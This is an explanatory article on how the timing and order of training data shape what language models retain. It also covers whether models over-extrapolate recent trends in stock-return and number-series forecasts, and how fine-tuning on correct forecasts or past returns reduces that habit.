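*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates, for the first process, how the finished model would differ if one example had been left out of one particular step. Its formula multiplies the learning rate at that step by the slope of the example's error, then by (1 − learning rate × curvature) for each later step. The curvature is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the model's weights change. In the one-number learner the curvature is 1, so the formula gives η(1 − η)^j again.

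In a large model the curvature depends on the later examples, so an early example's influence depends on what the later ones are about. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which keeps its influence if few similar texts follow but loses most of it if many do, because the model learns much the same things from them. An article about inflation would likewise lose influence mainly to other articles about inflation, and hardly any to even a million recipes. The economists' rule doesn't need to account for topic, because every quarter of a person's life brings a new inflation figure.

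### What the finished model retains

Running a finished model over its training text again shows directly which examples it has retained. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, did this in the original order and measured how well the model predicted the text from each training step. The resulting training re-evaluation curve would be flat if the model retained everything equally. They computed about 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

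The curves varied with when the text appeared in training. In some runs, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training, and the finished models predicted text from before the drop best. They did worse on text from after it, even though their predictions of new text had kept improving. When the rate fell linearly to zero, retention also declined for text from the very end of training. When the moving average covered more of the run, the best-retained text came from earlier in the run, as the formula for the one-number learner implies.

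A model might retain old text only by memorising it, so Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether timing affects what a model learns. They trained ten versions of a 610-million-parameter model, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run, and repeated this for three schedules. Under each schedule, the version that best predicted new code had seen the code-rich text at the low point of the curve, where the finished model's errors were smallest.

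The moving average alone gets the timing wrong, though. For the schedule that falls to zero, the settings Bergsma and colleagues report imply that the heaviest updates come about 70 percent of the way through training, but the final tenth was the best place for the code. They attribute such gaps to drift. An early update may still be part of the average, but the rest of the model has since changed so much that the update no longer helps with the text it came from. They therefore combine the moving-average weight with a factor that grows as training proceeds. With constants fitted on the smallest models, the predicted and actual curves correlated at about 0.98, even for much larger models. Drift makes models somewhat more like people, since it moves weight towards later examples.

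The same arithmetic may explain an odd result from Llama 3. Its developers tried ending pretraining with a short dose of mathematics problems. This helped the 8-billion-parameter model a great deal on a test of school mathematics but did nothing for the one with 405 billion. For the larger model, as Bergsma and colleagues point out, the dose lasted only about three steps, while the learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. The problems could barely have changed its weights. (It may also have had less to learn from them.)

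Data also helps less at the end of a restarted learning-rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues took a 3.9-billion-parameter model whose learning rate had reached zero and trained it on another 18 billion tokens. A block of mathematical text helped more halfway through this extra training than at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, even with the block placed halfway through, the model ended up worse at predicting mathematical text than before the extra training.

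It is less clear how much the earliest examples matter. Wang and colleagues studied a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, an open family whose developers saved copies throughout training. They found that examples had high influence in a brief opening phase, low influence for a long period afterwards, and gradually rising influence towards the end. They divided the influence scores by the learning rate, so the late rise leaves out the effect of the learning rate's decline. Bergsma and colleagues disagree about the opening phase, because both their curves and the moving average imply that particular early examples have almost no effect on the final weights.

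Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found yet another pattern. They estimated how far each example moved the model towards its final weights. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. By the end of training, 8 to 10 percent of examples moved the model away from its final weights, compared with at most 1 percent for most of the first half. The size of the contributions had no simple relation to the learning rate.

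That pattern is compatible with late examples having more weight. In the fine-tuning example with η = 0.01, the first report of 8 percent inflation moves the forecast by 0.06 points and the fiftieth by less than 0.04, because the forecast is already closer to 8. But after 50 steps, the fiftieth report has more weight in the average than the first. Nishida and colleagues measure something like the distance moved, while an economist's weight is closer to what Wang and colleagues measure, the effect of leaving one example out. Both studies make the simplifying assumption that plain gradient descent trained the models. There is good evidence that models retain late examples best, apart from those at the very end, but it remains unsettled whether training has anything like a formative childhood.

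### Mixing old data with new

Developers who fine-tune a model sometimes mix in general text like that used in pretraining, usually to stop the model from losing other abilities. This is called replay. In the one-number learner, replay can only dilute the new examples. If half the examples in the mix give 8 percent inflation and half give 2 percent, the forecast settles near 5 percent.

Kotha and Liang found that replay, which here meant mixing web text into fine-tuning, can make a model better at the new material. They fine-tuned 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following, with varying amounts of replay. The benefit was equivalent to having between 1.09 times (for code) and 1.87 times as much of the new material. Replay helped most when the new material was absent from pretraining, and it no longer helped when three-quarters of that material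 had already appeared there. In 8-billion-parameter models, it raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percent on web navigation and by 2 percent on questions in Basque.

The one-number learner can't reproduce this, because its old and new examples always compete to set the same number. Web text and mathematics compete much less and probably share a good deal, such as vocabulary and grammar. Two reports that give different answers to the same question do compete, so replaying reports of 2 percent inflation would probably still hold back a model that was learning to expect 8 percent, but Kotha and Liang did not test forecasts.

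The form of later training can also matter more than the order. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned one fact and then ten more. The models could still answer questions about the first fact 44 to 48 percent of the time when the later facts were taught through varied examples, but only 8 to 9 percent of the time when each was taught as one repeated statement. The first fact was equally far back in both cases, so position alone can't explain the difference.

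### Can a model tell when it learned something?

People often remember roughly when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, also contain information about when it learned something. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, each about different famous people under invented names so that knowledge from pretraining would not help.

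They then gave the model questions about the names, recorded its activations, and averaged them for each set. Along one direction, the six averages fell in the order the model had trained on the sets. A simple classifier that used only the activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. It worked on names it had not been trained on. In a version of the experiment with two sets, the researchers fine-tuned the model to report which set a name came from, and it was right about 80 percent of the time.

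Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the classifier was only detecting the model's confidence, and found that confidence did not fully explain the result. The signal mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a name. When they trained the model on an earlier set again at the end, that set's average moved to the most recent position. But more training on a set also shifted its average in the "recent" direction, so the signal reflects both order and repetition. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63 percent of the time, although by then the model had trained on every set equally recently.

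These results don't show that the model treats later data as more reliable. The six sets were about different people and never contradicted one another, and the researchers don't claim that models use the signal in normal operation. A person may likewise remember that one book came before another and still believe the first. To test this, researchers could teach a model contradictory claims at different stages and check whether its answers favour the later one. Even that result wouldn't show that the model relied on the encoded order, since later training might simply have overwritten the earlier claim.

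### Training order, calendar date and frequency

A person lives through each year once and in order. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so an article from 1975 may come after one from 2020, and the events of 1975 may appear in thousands of documents from every decade since. We therefore have to distinguish three things that largely coincide in a person's life: when an example appears in training, the date of the events it describes, and how often the same information occurs.

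In the one-number learner, shuffling removes the link between the first two, so the learner discounts old events only if the data are in chronological order. Suppose 30 percent of the examples come from a high-inflation period and give 8 percent, and the rest give 2 percent. If they arrive in random order, the forecast ends up near 3.8 percent on average, which is the average of the data, whatever the learning-rate schedule. If the high-inflation examples all come last, the schedule in the table's middle column gives a forecast of about 6 percent, compared with about 5.5 percent under the human rule.

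Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested the effect of ordering in real pretraining. They trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One was trained on text from 2018 to 2025 in the order a web archive had collected it, and the other on shuffled text from 2020 to 2024. The researchers then asked the models questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year.

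The two models did about equally well on general tests, but they knew about different years. Fabre and colleagues saved a copy of the ordered model after each year of text, and each copy did best on the year just before its data ended. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on 2024, although its training data included that year. Other open models they tested, including Olmo 3, also did worse on recent years. The comparison is imperfect because the final ordered model had an extra year of pages in which to find facts about 2024, but that would not explain why the earlier copies peaked just before their own cutoffs.

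The ordered model forgot less than the moving average would suggest. Each year of text took about 75,000 steps. If the weight decay was the usual 0.1, updates from earlier years would have made up well under 1 percent of the total weight in the average. The final model did get worse at recalling older facts, but it still recalled more of them than other open models of similar size. Old pages stay on the web, so later crawls repeat old facts.

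A controlled experiment helps to explain why ordered training favours the latest facts. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on invented biographies of people who change jobs and employers between 2000 and 2024. Only the order of the records differed between models. Models trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any period, while those trained on chronological records did well on the latest facts but badly on earlier years, even when the question and the training records both gave the year. Zhao and Zhu argue that in ordered training, records close together nearly always name the same employer, so the model can predict the employer well without using the date. In shuffled records, different employers appear close together, so the model needs the date to predict the right one.

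Neither kind of model is much like a person. The 65-year-old gives recent inflation more weight but also knows that the high inflation was in the 1970s. The ordered models favoured recent facts because they had not learned to use dates, while the shuffled models used dates but favoured recent facts less.

The ordered models also learned faster afterwards. With the same fine-tuning method and learning rate, they needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps than the shuffled models to learn a new or corrected fact. When the records carried no dates, correcting a fact at the largest model size took 49 steps in an ordered model and 118 in a shuffled one. This was mainly because the new fact produced larger gradients in the ordered models, so each step changed them more. A real model's gain therefore depends on how its earlier training was arranged as well as on the learning rate.

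How often a fact appears in training matters too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall common facts better than rare ones, and that the difference appears early in pretraining. Even in Fabre and colleagues' ordered model, answers about 2024 were far better for the most popular subjects than for obscure ones. Fabre and colleagues suggest that repetition also explains why the shuffled model did best on older years, since old facts have had longer to spread across the web. They did not vary repetition separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

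Repetition may lead a model to prefer an outdated fact even when it has stored the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a post such as head of state or chief executive. When a model could produce the newer name, it still favoured the older one by default in 4 to 10 percent of cases. Adding a date to the question led the model to give the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of those cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the older names had appeared more often in pretraining, but they tested this only indirectly.

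The inflation of the 1970s could weigh heavily in a model's forecasts because people have been writing about it for fifty years, even though it ended long ago and the model was trained on text about it in no particular order. A decade of stable prices gives people much less to write about, so it may count for less in a model than in the memory of someone who lived through it.

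## Do language models extrapolate recent trends?

A model can also get information about recent events from its context, with no change to its weights. For example, a researcher can put last year's stock returns or this morning's news in the prompt and ask for a forecast. Several models have extrapolated from the latest returns in a series much as human investors do, though some larger models avoid this error in simple cases. Small models mostly change their forecasts too little when given news about a political or economic question.

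### What a coefficient reveals

Suppose a share returns 8, −4, 2 and −1 percent in four successive weeks. After each of the first three weeks, a forecaster predicts that the next week's return will be half the latest one.

| Latest return | Forecast for next week | Next week's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 4% | −4% |
| −4% | −2% | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | −1% |

A regression of the forecasts on the latest return gives a coefficient of 0.5, meaning that each extra point of return raises the forecast by half a point. A regression of the returns that followed on the same latest return gives −0.5. The forecaster expects half of every move to continue, but half of it reverses. The first coefficient alone would not show a mistake, since 0.5 would be correct if returns did continue that way. Researchers can add the returns of earlier weeks to the regression to see how quickly their influence on the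 forecast fades.

### The first tests on stock returns

Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, took 300 *Wall Street Journal* headlines from each month from 1984 to 2021 and had GPT-3.5 predict whether the news in each would raise or lower the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Bybee combined the predictions into a monthly index of optimism, which had a correlation of 0.32 with the market's return over the previous twelve months, compared with 0.17 for a long-running survey of individual investors. Like the surveys that Greenwood and Shleifer studied, the index tended to be high before poor returns.

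GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have included the outcomes of most of these stories. Bybee therefore repeated the exercise with articles from the following eighteen months. Over 79 weeks, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the investor survey, so memory of the outcomes can't explain the resemblance to investors.

But the model processed one headline at a time and was never shown a trend. Bybee points out that the bias could come from the model's weights or from the news. If journalists write more cheerfully after the market has risen, even a model that interprets every headline sensibly will produce an index that follows past returns. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) used the same method with a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, and found broadly similar correlations with surveys for 13 of 14 economic variables. The result therefore doesn't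 depend on one model, but it could still come from the headlines.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o about 1,300 contests from the stock-ranking platform that Da, Huang and Jin had studied. For each contest, the model received only the ten stocks' returns for the past twelve weeks, without company names, and ranked the stocks for the week ahead.

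The coefficient on the latest week's return was 38.84 for GPT-4o and 12.62 for people. For the week before, the coefficients were 2.94 and 2.31. GPT-4o therefore ranked a stock almost four places higher if its return in the latest week was 10 percentage points higher, while people ranked it a little over one place higher. The same difference a week earlier raised a stock's rank by only about a quarter of a place for both. Subsequent actual returns had no clear relation to the latest week's returns and tended to reverse the moves of the three weeks before it. Stocks that the model ranked highly because of their past returns later did worse.

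The size of the model's coefficient is hard to interpret because a ranking doesn't show how large the predicted differences are. A model that predicts nearly equal returns for ten stocks can give the same ranking as one that predicts huge differences. People also had other information about the companies, while the model had only past returns. The contests do show which way GPT-4o projected the returns, and that it relied on the latest week far more than on earlier ones.

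The resemblance to people is also incomplete. People reacted more to losses than to gains, but GPT-4o reacted most strongly to recent gains. In another test, on monthly S&P 500 returns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighted past returns similarly to GPT-4o, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.78.

### Series with a known answer

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment with computer-generated series on six models from 2023 and 2024. They showed each model a chart of 40 past values, had it forecast later ones, and repeated this for four more rounds as new values appeared. They varied the persistence of the series, which is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next value, from 0 to 1. They then calculated the persistence that each model's forecasts implied.

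The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied persistence close to the true level. Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as the smaller versions, implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low. People make the same error. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to rank stocks, so their result may not apply even to larger models from the same period.

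The three larger models also implied too much persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, but the measure magnifies small errors at that distance. If the true persistence is 0.2, the right forecast keeps almost none (0.2^5) of today's deviation from the average. A forecast that keeps 3 percent of it is hardly worse, yet it implies a persistence of 0.5, because 0.5^5 is about 0.03. The larger models' one-step forecasts became more biased when the prompt described the kind of process behind the series, although the same information had made no difference to people.

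Bini and colleagues also gave twelve models ten questions that psychologists have used to study errors in people's beliefs, including four about extrapolating too far. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, its smaller version to five, and its predecessor to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. However, these questions are famous, so a model may have learned the answers from textbooks, which is less likely with a freshly generated series.

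The improvement with size does not hold reliably across model families. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, overreacts in the same kind of task at all six levels of persistence.

### Models as traders

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), the models also had simulated money at stake. Twenty copies of a model, or a mixture of two models, traded a share for 20 rounds. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5 percent, so the share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout. The prompt included this value.

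Across 14 models, forecasts nevertheless followed recent returns. The table gives the coefficients for the nearest and the most distant forecast.

| Past return | Forecast for the current round | Forecast ten rounds ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest | 0.121 | 0.608 |
| Second latest | 0.219 | 0.565 |
| Third latest | 0.189 | 0.316 |
| Fourth latest | 0.109 | 0.084 |

A 10 percent rise in the latest round raised the return the models expected over ten rounds by about 6 percentage points. The latest return had the most influence on these long-range forecasts, but the nearest forecasts depended most on the return before it. Ouyang and Sui compare the declining weights on older returns to human memory, but the prompt in their appendix lists only the last three prices, enough to calculate two returns. Older returns could influence a forecast mainly through the notes each trader carried from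 round to round, which may explain some of the decline.

Following a trend can also be the right forecast in a market, because prices depend on what other traders expect. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market of six forecasters with this rule:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The share's fundamental value is 60, and if all six forecasters predict 60, the price is 60. But if all six keep predicting 80, the price is about 79, and a forecaster who predicted 60 instead would earn nothing for accuracy. The most advanced of the 15 models settled on the fundamental value when they traded with copies of themselves, but followed trends when they traded with trend-followers, which sometimes raised their profits and made prices less stable.

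The coefficients in Ouyang and Sui's market may therefore reflect both a habit of extrapolating and a reasonable guess about what the other traders will do. The traders' notes partly support this. When the price was above 14, the traders more often wrote that it was too high and that they planned to sell to later buyers.

Individual models also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the price less than one unit away from 14. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, it was typically off by about 10 units.

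### Slow reactions to news

People on the website Metaculus publish probabilities for future events and revise them as news arrives. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used the site to build EvolveCast, a test of 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave a probability for each question without the news and again with it. Yuan and colleagues compared how much each model's probability changed with the change in Metaculus's combined forecast.

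By that standard, the models changed their forecasts too little. When they stated their probabilities, the direction of change matched the crowd's in only 22 to 35 percent of cases, counting "no change" as a third direction. The scoring explains some of the mismatch. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. A model that sensibly answered 6 both times would be marked wrong if the crowd had moved from 60 to 61 percent.

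Yuan and colleagues also asked some of the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The two largest of these models agreed with the crowd in 47 and 49 percent of cases, compared with about 35 percent when they gave probabilities. So these models often identified the direction of the news even when their stated probabilities did not reflect it. Showing them all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, made their probabilities match the crowd's movements less often.

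The crowd is also an imperfect standard, because its members could read anything, while the models saw only a title and headline selected by a search program. If other information also moved the crowd, the models were right to react less than it did.

Other studies compare models with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every pretrained model it tested updated too little, though larger ones followed the rule more closely. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), however, models updated too much when advice contradicted their answers, changing their confidence 2.58 times as much as the rule prescribes.

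In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models the results of up to 100 coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2), so eight heads in ten flips give 9/12, or 0.75. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. However, the researchers took these probabilities from the answer tokens, and token probabilities can be more extreme than the probability the model assigns to the coin landing heads.

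### How one forecaster can do both

A forecaster who starts from the most prominent figure and moves only halfway to the right answer can overreact to a number series and underreact to news. In a series, the forecaster starts from the latest value, which is the new information. If that value is 10 and the right forecast is 2, the forecaster stops at 6, which is too high. With news, the forecaster starts from the old forecast. If that forecast gave an event a 30 percent chance and the news should raise it to 50 percent, the forecaster stops at 40 percent, which is too low.

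A fixed gain, which means always closing the same fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, would have a similar effect. A forecaster with a gain of 0.5 overreacts when the right gain is 0.2 and underreacts when it is 0.8. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes models in roughly these terms, as learners that update in a regular way but discount older evidence.

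Both accounts fit the finding that overreaction is worst when shocks are short-lived. The first account is harder to apply to EvolveCast, because the models did not see their earlier answers when they read the news. If something kept their forecasts from changing more, it was the wording of the question together with what the models had learned in training.

Bybee's study comes closest to showing both extrapolation and underreaction in one model. It used the same headlines to get GPT-3.5's predictions for the stock market and the wider economy. The stock market predictions followed past returns. When GPT-3.5 predicted a rise in one of the economic variables, the outcome tended to exceed professional forecasts, with a correlation of 0.14 across the variables. Bybee interprets this as the underreaction that economists have often found in such forecasts. But these are the professionals' errors,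 so they don't directly show that GPT-3.5 underreacted.

### Newer models and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better in EvolveCast than ordinary models of the same size and family. Among 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the reasoning model had 35 percent agreement with the crowd's direction and the ordinary model had 26 percent. Among 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the figures were 34 and 22 percent. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, however, Gemini 3 Flash seemed to infer how the other forecasters were reasoning, which raised its profits but made prices more volatile.

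Newer models seem less prone to simple extrapolation, but they still make errors when updating. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had four models forecast US economic figures shortly before the figures were released. On demand and inflation, GPT-5 came close to the professional consensus, while Qwen3-235B relied on outdated figures and sometimes got the direction wrong. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. The market experiments only went up to models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and more capable models now exist.

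### Where the habit might come from

The most popular explanation is that models imitate people who extrapolate. Financial writers often expect recent winners to keep winning, and a model trained to predict their text may learn to make the same forecasts. Chen and colleagues argue for this explanation, while Ouyang and Sui offer it as a hypothesis and explicitly leave the question open. Neither study varied the training data.

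Some of the evidence is hard to explain as imitation of investors. Models also overreact to computer-generated series that have nothing to do with finance. A model that had simply copied investors should react more to losses than to gains, but GPT-4o reacted more to recent gains. It could name extrapolation as a common error and summarise the research on short-term reversals, yet it did not use this information in its forecasts. Telling it to act as a sophisticated hedge fund investor made almost no difference to them.

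Human feedback may also lead models to extrapolate, since post-training rewards the answers that people prefer, and people may prefer forecasts that continue a trend. Bini and colleagues mention feedback only as a possible reason why larger models' attitudes to risk resemble people's. They suggest that larger models make better forecasts because they have more data and computing power. They tested neither explanation. A direct test would compare forecasts from the same model before and after training on human feedback. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and from the same family, so their different results in the trading experiment hint that later training matters, but their developer may have changed several things at once.

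Finally, extrapolation may come from a general ability to continue patterns, which models learn in pretraining. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) summarises earlier work in which general-purpose language models continued number series without extra training, sometimes about as well as purpose-built programs. This ability explains why a model can use a series of returns, but not why it gives too much weight to the latest one, since a model that continues patterns well would also predict reversals when returns tend to reverse.

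The excess extrapolation could arise if most number series in the training text are persistent, as populations, prices and temperatures are. Expecting the next value to stay near the last would then work well on average but fail on series whose shocks fade quickly. People in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment may have brought a similar habit from outside the laboratory. On this explanation, a model's extrapolation in context would come from its training history, but none of these studies measured how persistent the series in the training data were.

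## Can fine-tuning remove a model's habit of extrapolating?

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's overreaction in a simple forecasting task if the training examples contain the correct forecasts. Nobody knows the correct forecasts for stock returns, so researchers have to train the model on returns from some past period, and it learns the patterns of that period.

The most direct evidence comes from *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, in which Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune the open model Qwen3-32B. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

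### Errors and revisions

Their first exercise copies an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues ran with people. The model receives 40 values of a computer-generated series and forecasts the next two. It then receives one more value, forecasts the next two again, and so on. It therefore forecasts each value twice, first from two steps away and then from one. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast.

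Suppose a forecaster first predicts 0, raises the forecast to 10 after seeing a new value, and the outcome is 6. The revision is +10 and the error is −4. If this is typical, a regression of errors on revisions gives a coefficient of −0.4, meaning the forecaster overshoots by 4 points for every 10 points of revision. A rational forecaster's errors would be unrelated to the revisions, so the coefficient would be zero.

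The original Qwen model's coefficient was −0.456 when the series had no persistence, meaning each value was independent of the last. The overreaction shrank as persistence rose, as it did in the human experiment, and the coefficient was −0.260 at a persistence of 1, where every shock is permanent.

Gao and colleagues first tried to correct the model's extrapolation with prompts. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it helped somewhat, but the coefficients, which ranged from −0.438 to −0.150, all remained statistically significant.

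### Training on correct forecasts

They then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 forecasts from other series of the same kind. They had generated the series themselves, so they could calculate the correct forecast in each case, and the model learned to give that forecast regardless of which value actually came next.

After this training, the coefficient was −0.073 for series with no persistence and −0.027 for those with a persistence of 1. None of the six coefficients was statistically significant, but all were slightly negative, so a little overreaction may remain.

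Random noise in a forecast can make the coefficient negative even without overreaction, as Afrouzi and colleagues explain in a 2021 version of their paper. If noise adds 5 to the second forecast, it raises the revision by 5 and lowers the error by 5. Such noise may explain part of the −0.260 for the most persistent series, where the correct forecast is the latest value.

The spread of the forecasts is clearer evidence, because correct forecasts should all lie close to the average when shocks fade quickly. The table compares the standard deviation of the model's one-step forecasts with the value implied by the process that generated the series.

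| Persistence | Correct forecasts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves, as they would if the model mostly repeated the latest value. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the change from the latest value, since answering zero meant repeating it. After fine-tuning, the forecasts varied by close to the correct amount, except for the least persistent series.

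After fine-tuning, the model made good forecasts one step ahead, but its two-step forecasts improved much less. With no persistence, they should all have been 0, but they averaged 6 and had a standard deviation of 12. These bad first forecasts also make the revisions larger for reasons unrelated to the latest value, which pulls the regression coefficient towards zero.

Gao and colleagues believe that the original bias came from financial writing in the pretraining data, and that human feedback may have strengthened it. The success of fine-tuning doesn't confirm this, because training on correct answers could remove a bias whatever its origin.

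### Training on a decade of stock returns

In the second exercise, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on stock returns from 2001 to 2011. Each example gave twelve months of a company's returns, without names or dates, and the answer was its actual return the following month. They used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, then tested the model on S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024.

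The next table shows how much weight each past return had in the model's forecasts. The last column shows how past returns were related to the returns that followed during the test period.

| Past return | Original forecasts | Fine-tuned forecasts | Actual returns, 2016–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest month | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| One month earlier | 0.111 | −0.062 | −0.020 |
| Two months earlier | 0.035 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
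| Three months earlier | 0.038 | −0.022 | −0.017 |

If one company's latest return was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the original model forecast that its next return would be about 3.9 points higher. The fine-tuned model forecast that it would be 1.2 points lower. The actual next return was about half a point lower on average, though this estimate is noisy. So the fine-tuned model correctly predicted a reversal, but one about two and a half times as large as the one that occurred.

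Fine-tuning made the model's forecasts only slightly more useful. When the original model forecast a return one point higher, the actual return was 0.074 points lower on average. After fine-tuning, the actual return was 0.136 points higher, compared with one point for an ideal forecaster. The forecasts still explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

Fine-tuning removed the model's habit of extrapolating, but it also made its forecasts too optimistic. Actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1 percent a month, while the fine-tuned model's forecasts averaged 2.9 percent, which compounds to about 41 percent a year. The regressions don't show this error because they compare companies within the same month.

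### What if the pattern changed?

The two exercises taught the model different things. In the first, the correct answer depended on how persistent each series was, which the model had to estimate from the 40 values in its prompt. If the next series is more persistent, the model can adjust its forecast without further training.

In the second exercise, twelve volatile monthly returns give almost no evidence of whether reversals are still common. The model has to rely on what it learned in training, which is that stocks that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse the next month. Its expectation of reversals therefore comes from one period, which included the financial crisis of 2008.

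If returns began to persist instead of reversing, a company with a return 10 points higher in one month might earn half a point more in the next. The fine-tuned model would forecast a return 1.2 points lower and be wrong by 1.7 points. The original model would forecast one 3.9 points higher and be wrong by 3.4. If we consider only the latest month's return, the fine-tuned model stays closer to the truth until the actual coefficient rises above about 0.14, halfway between the two models' coefficients of −0.120 and 0.394. The correction is therefore fairly safe, mainly because the original model extrapolated so much.

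The fine-tuned model resembles an investor who learned about the market between 2001 and 2011 and still expects it to behave as it did then. But in Malmendier and Nagel's account, such an investor would keep learning, and the later years would count for more and more, whereas the model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Fine-tuning copies of the model on different decades would show how much the choice of period matters, but Gao and colleagues used only one period.

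The first exercise tested the correction only on series with the same six levels of persistence as the training series. None of these levels were negative, so the fine-tuning included no series that tend to swing from one side of their average to the other, for which the correct forecast after a high value is below average.

### Ideal guesses or actual outcomes

It may be better to train a model on an ideal forecaster's predictions than on actual outcomes. Gao and colleagues' exercises can't settle this, because they differed in their tasks as well as their answers. A task in which the model recommends flights provides a cleaner comparison.

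In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had models play a travel assistant that must work out a user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, then learns which one the user preferred. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

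One version of the model learned from the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. These were the best guesses given the evidence so far, and some were wrong. Another version learned from the user's true choices, which were always right but could depend on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. Training on realised stock returns has a similar drawback, since most of what moves a stock in a given month is unpredictable.

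Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using Gemma-2 9B for their main results. On new conversations, the version trained on ideal guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on true choices and 33 percent for random guessing. This measure favours the first version, which was trained to imitate the program, but the two versions also differed internally.

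To find out how, Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple classifiers to estimate from each model's activations what it had inferred about the user. They applied the exact rule for choosing a flight to these estimates, which they call the model's decoded beliefs, and compared the results with the model's own recommendations.

| Training answers | Model's own choices | Exact rule applied to its decoded beliefs |
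| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal guesses | 84% | 86% |
| True choices | 69% | 78% |

The exact rule hardly helped the version trained on ideal guesses, which was already choosing about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. Its remaining errors came mostly from those beliefs. This is what Tsvilodub and colleagues mean by "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". The other version was not fully using the information it had about the user.

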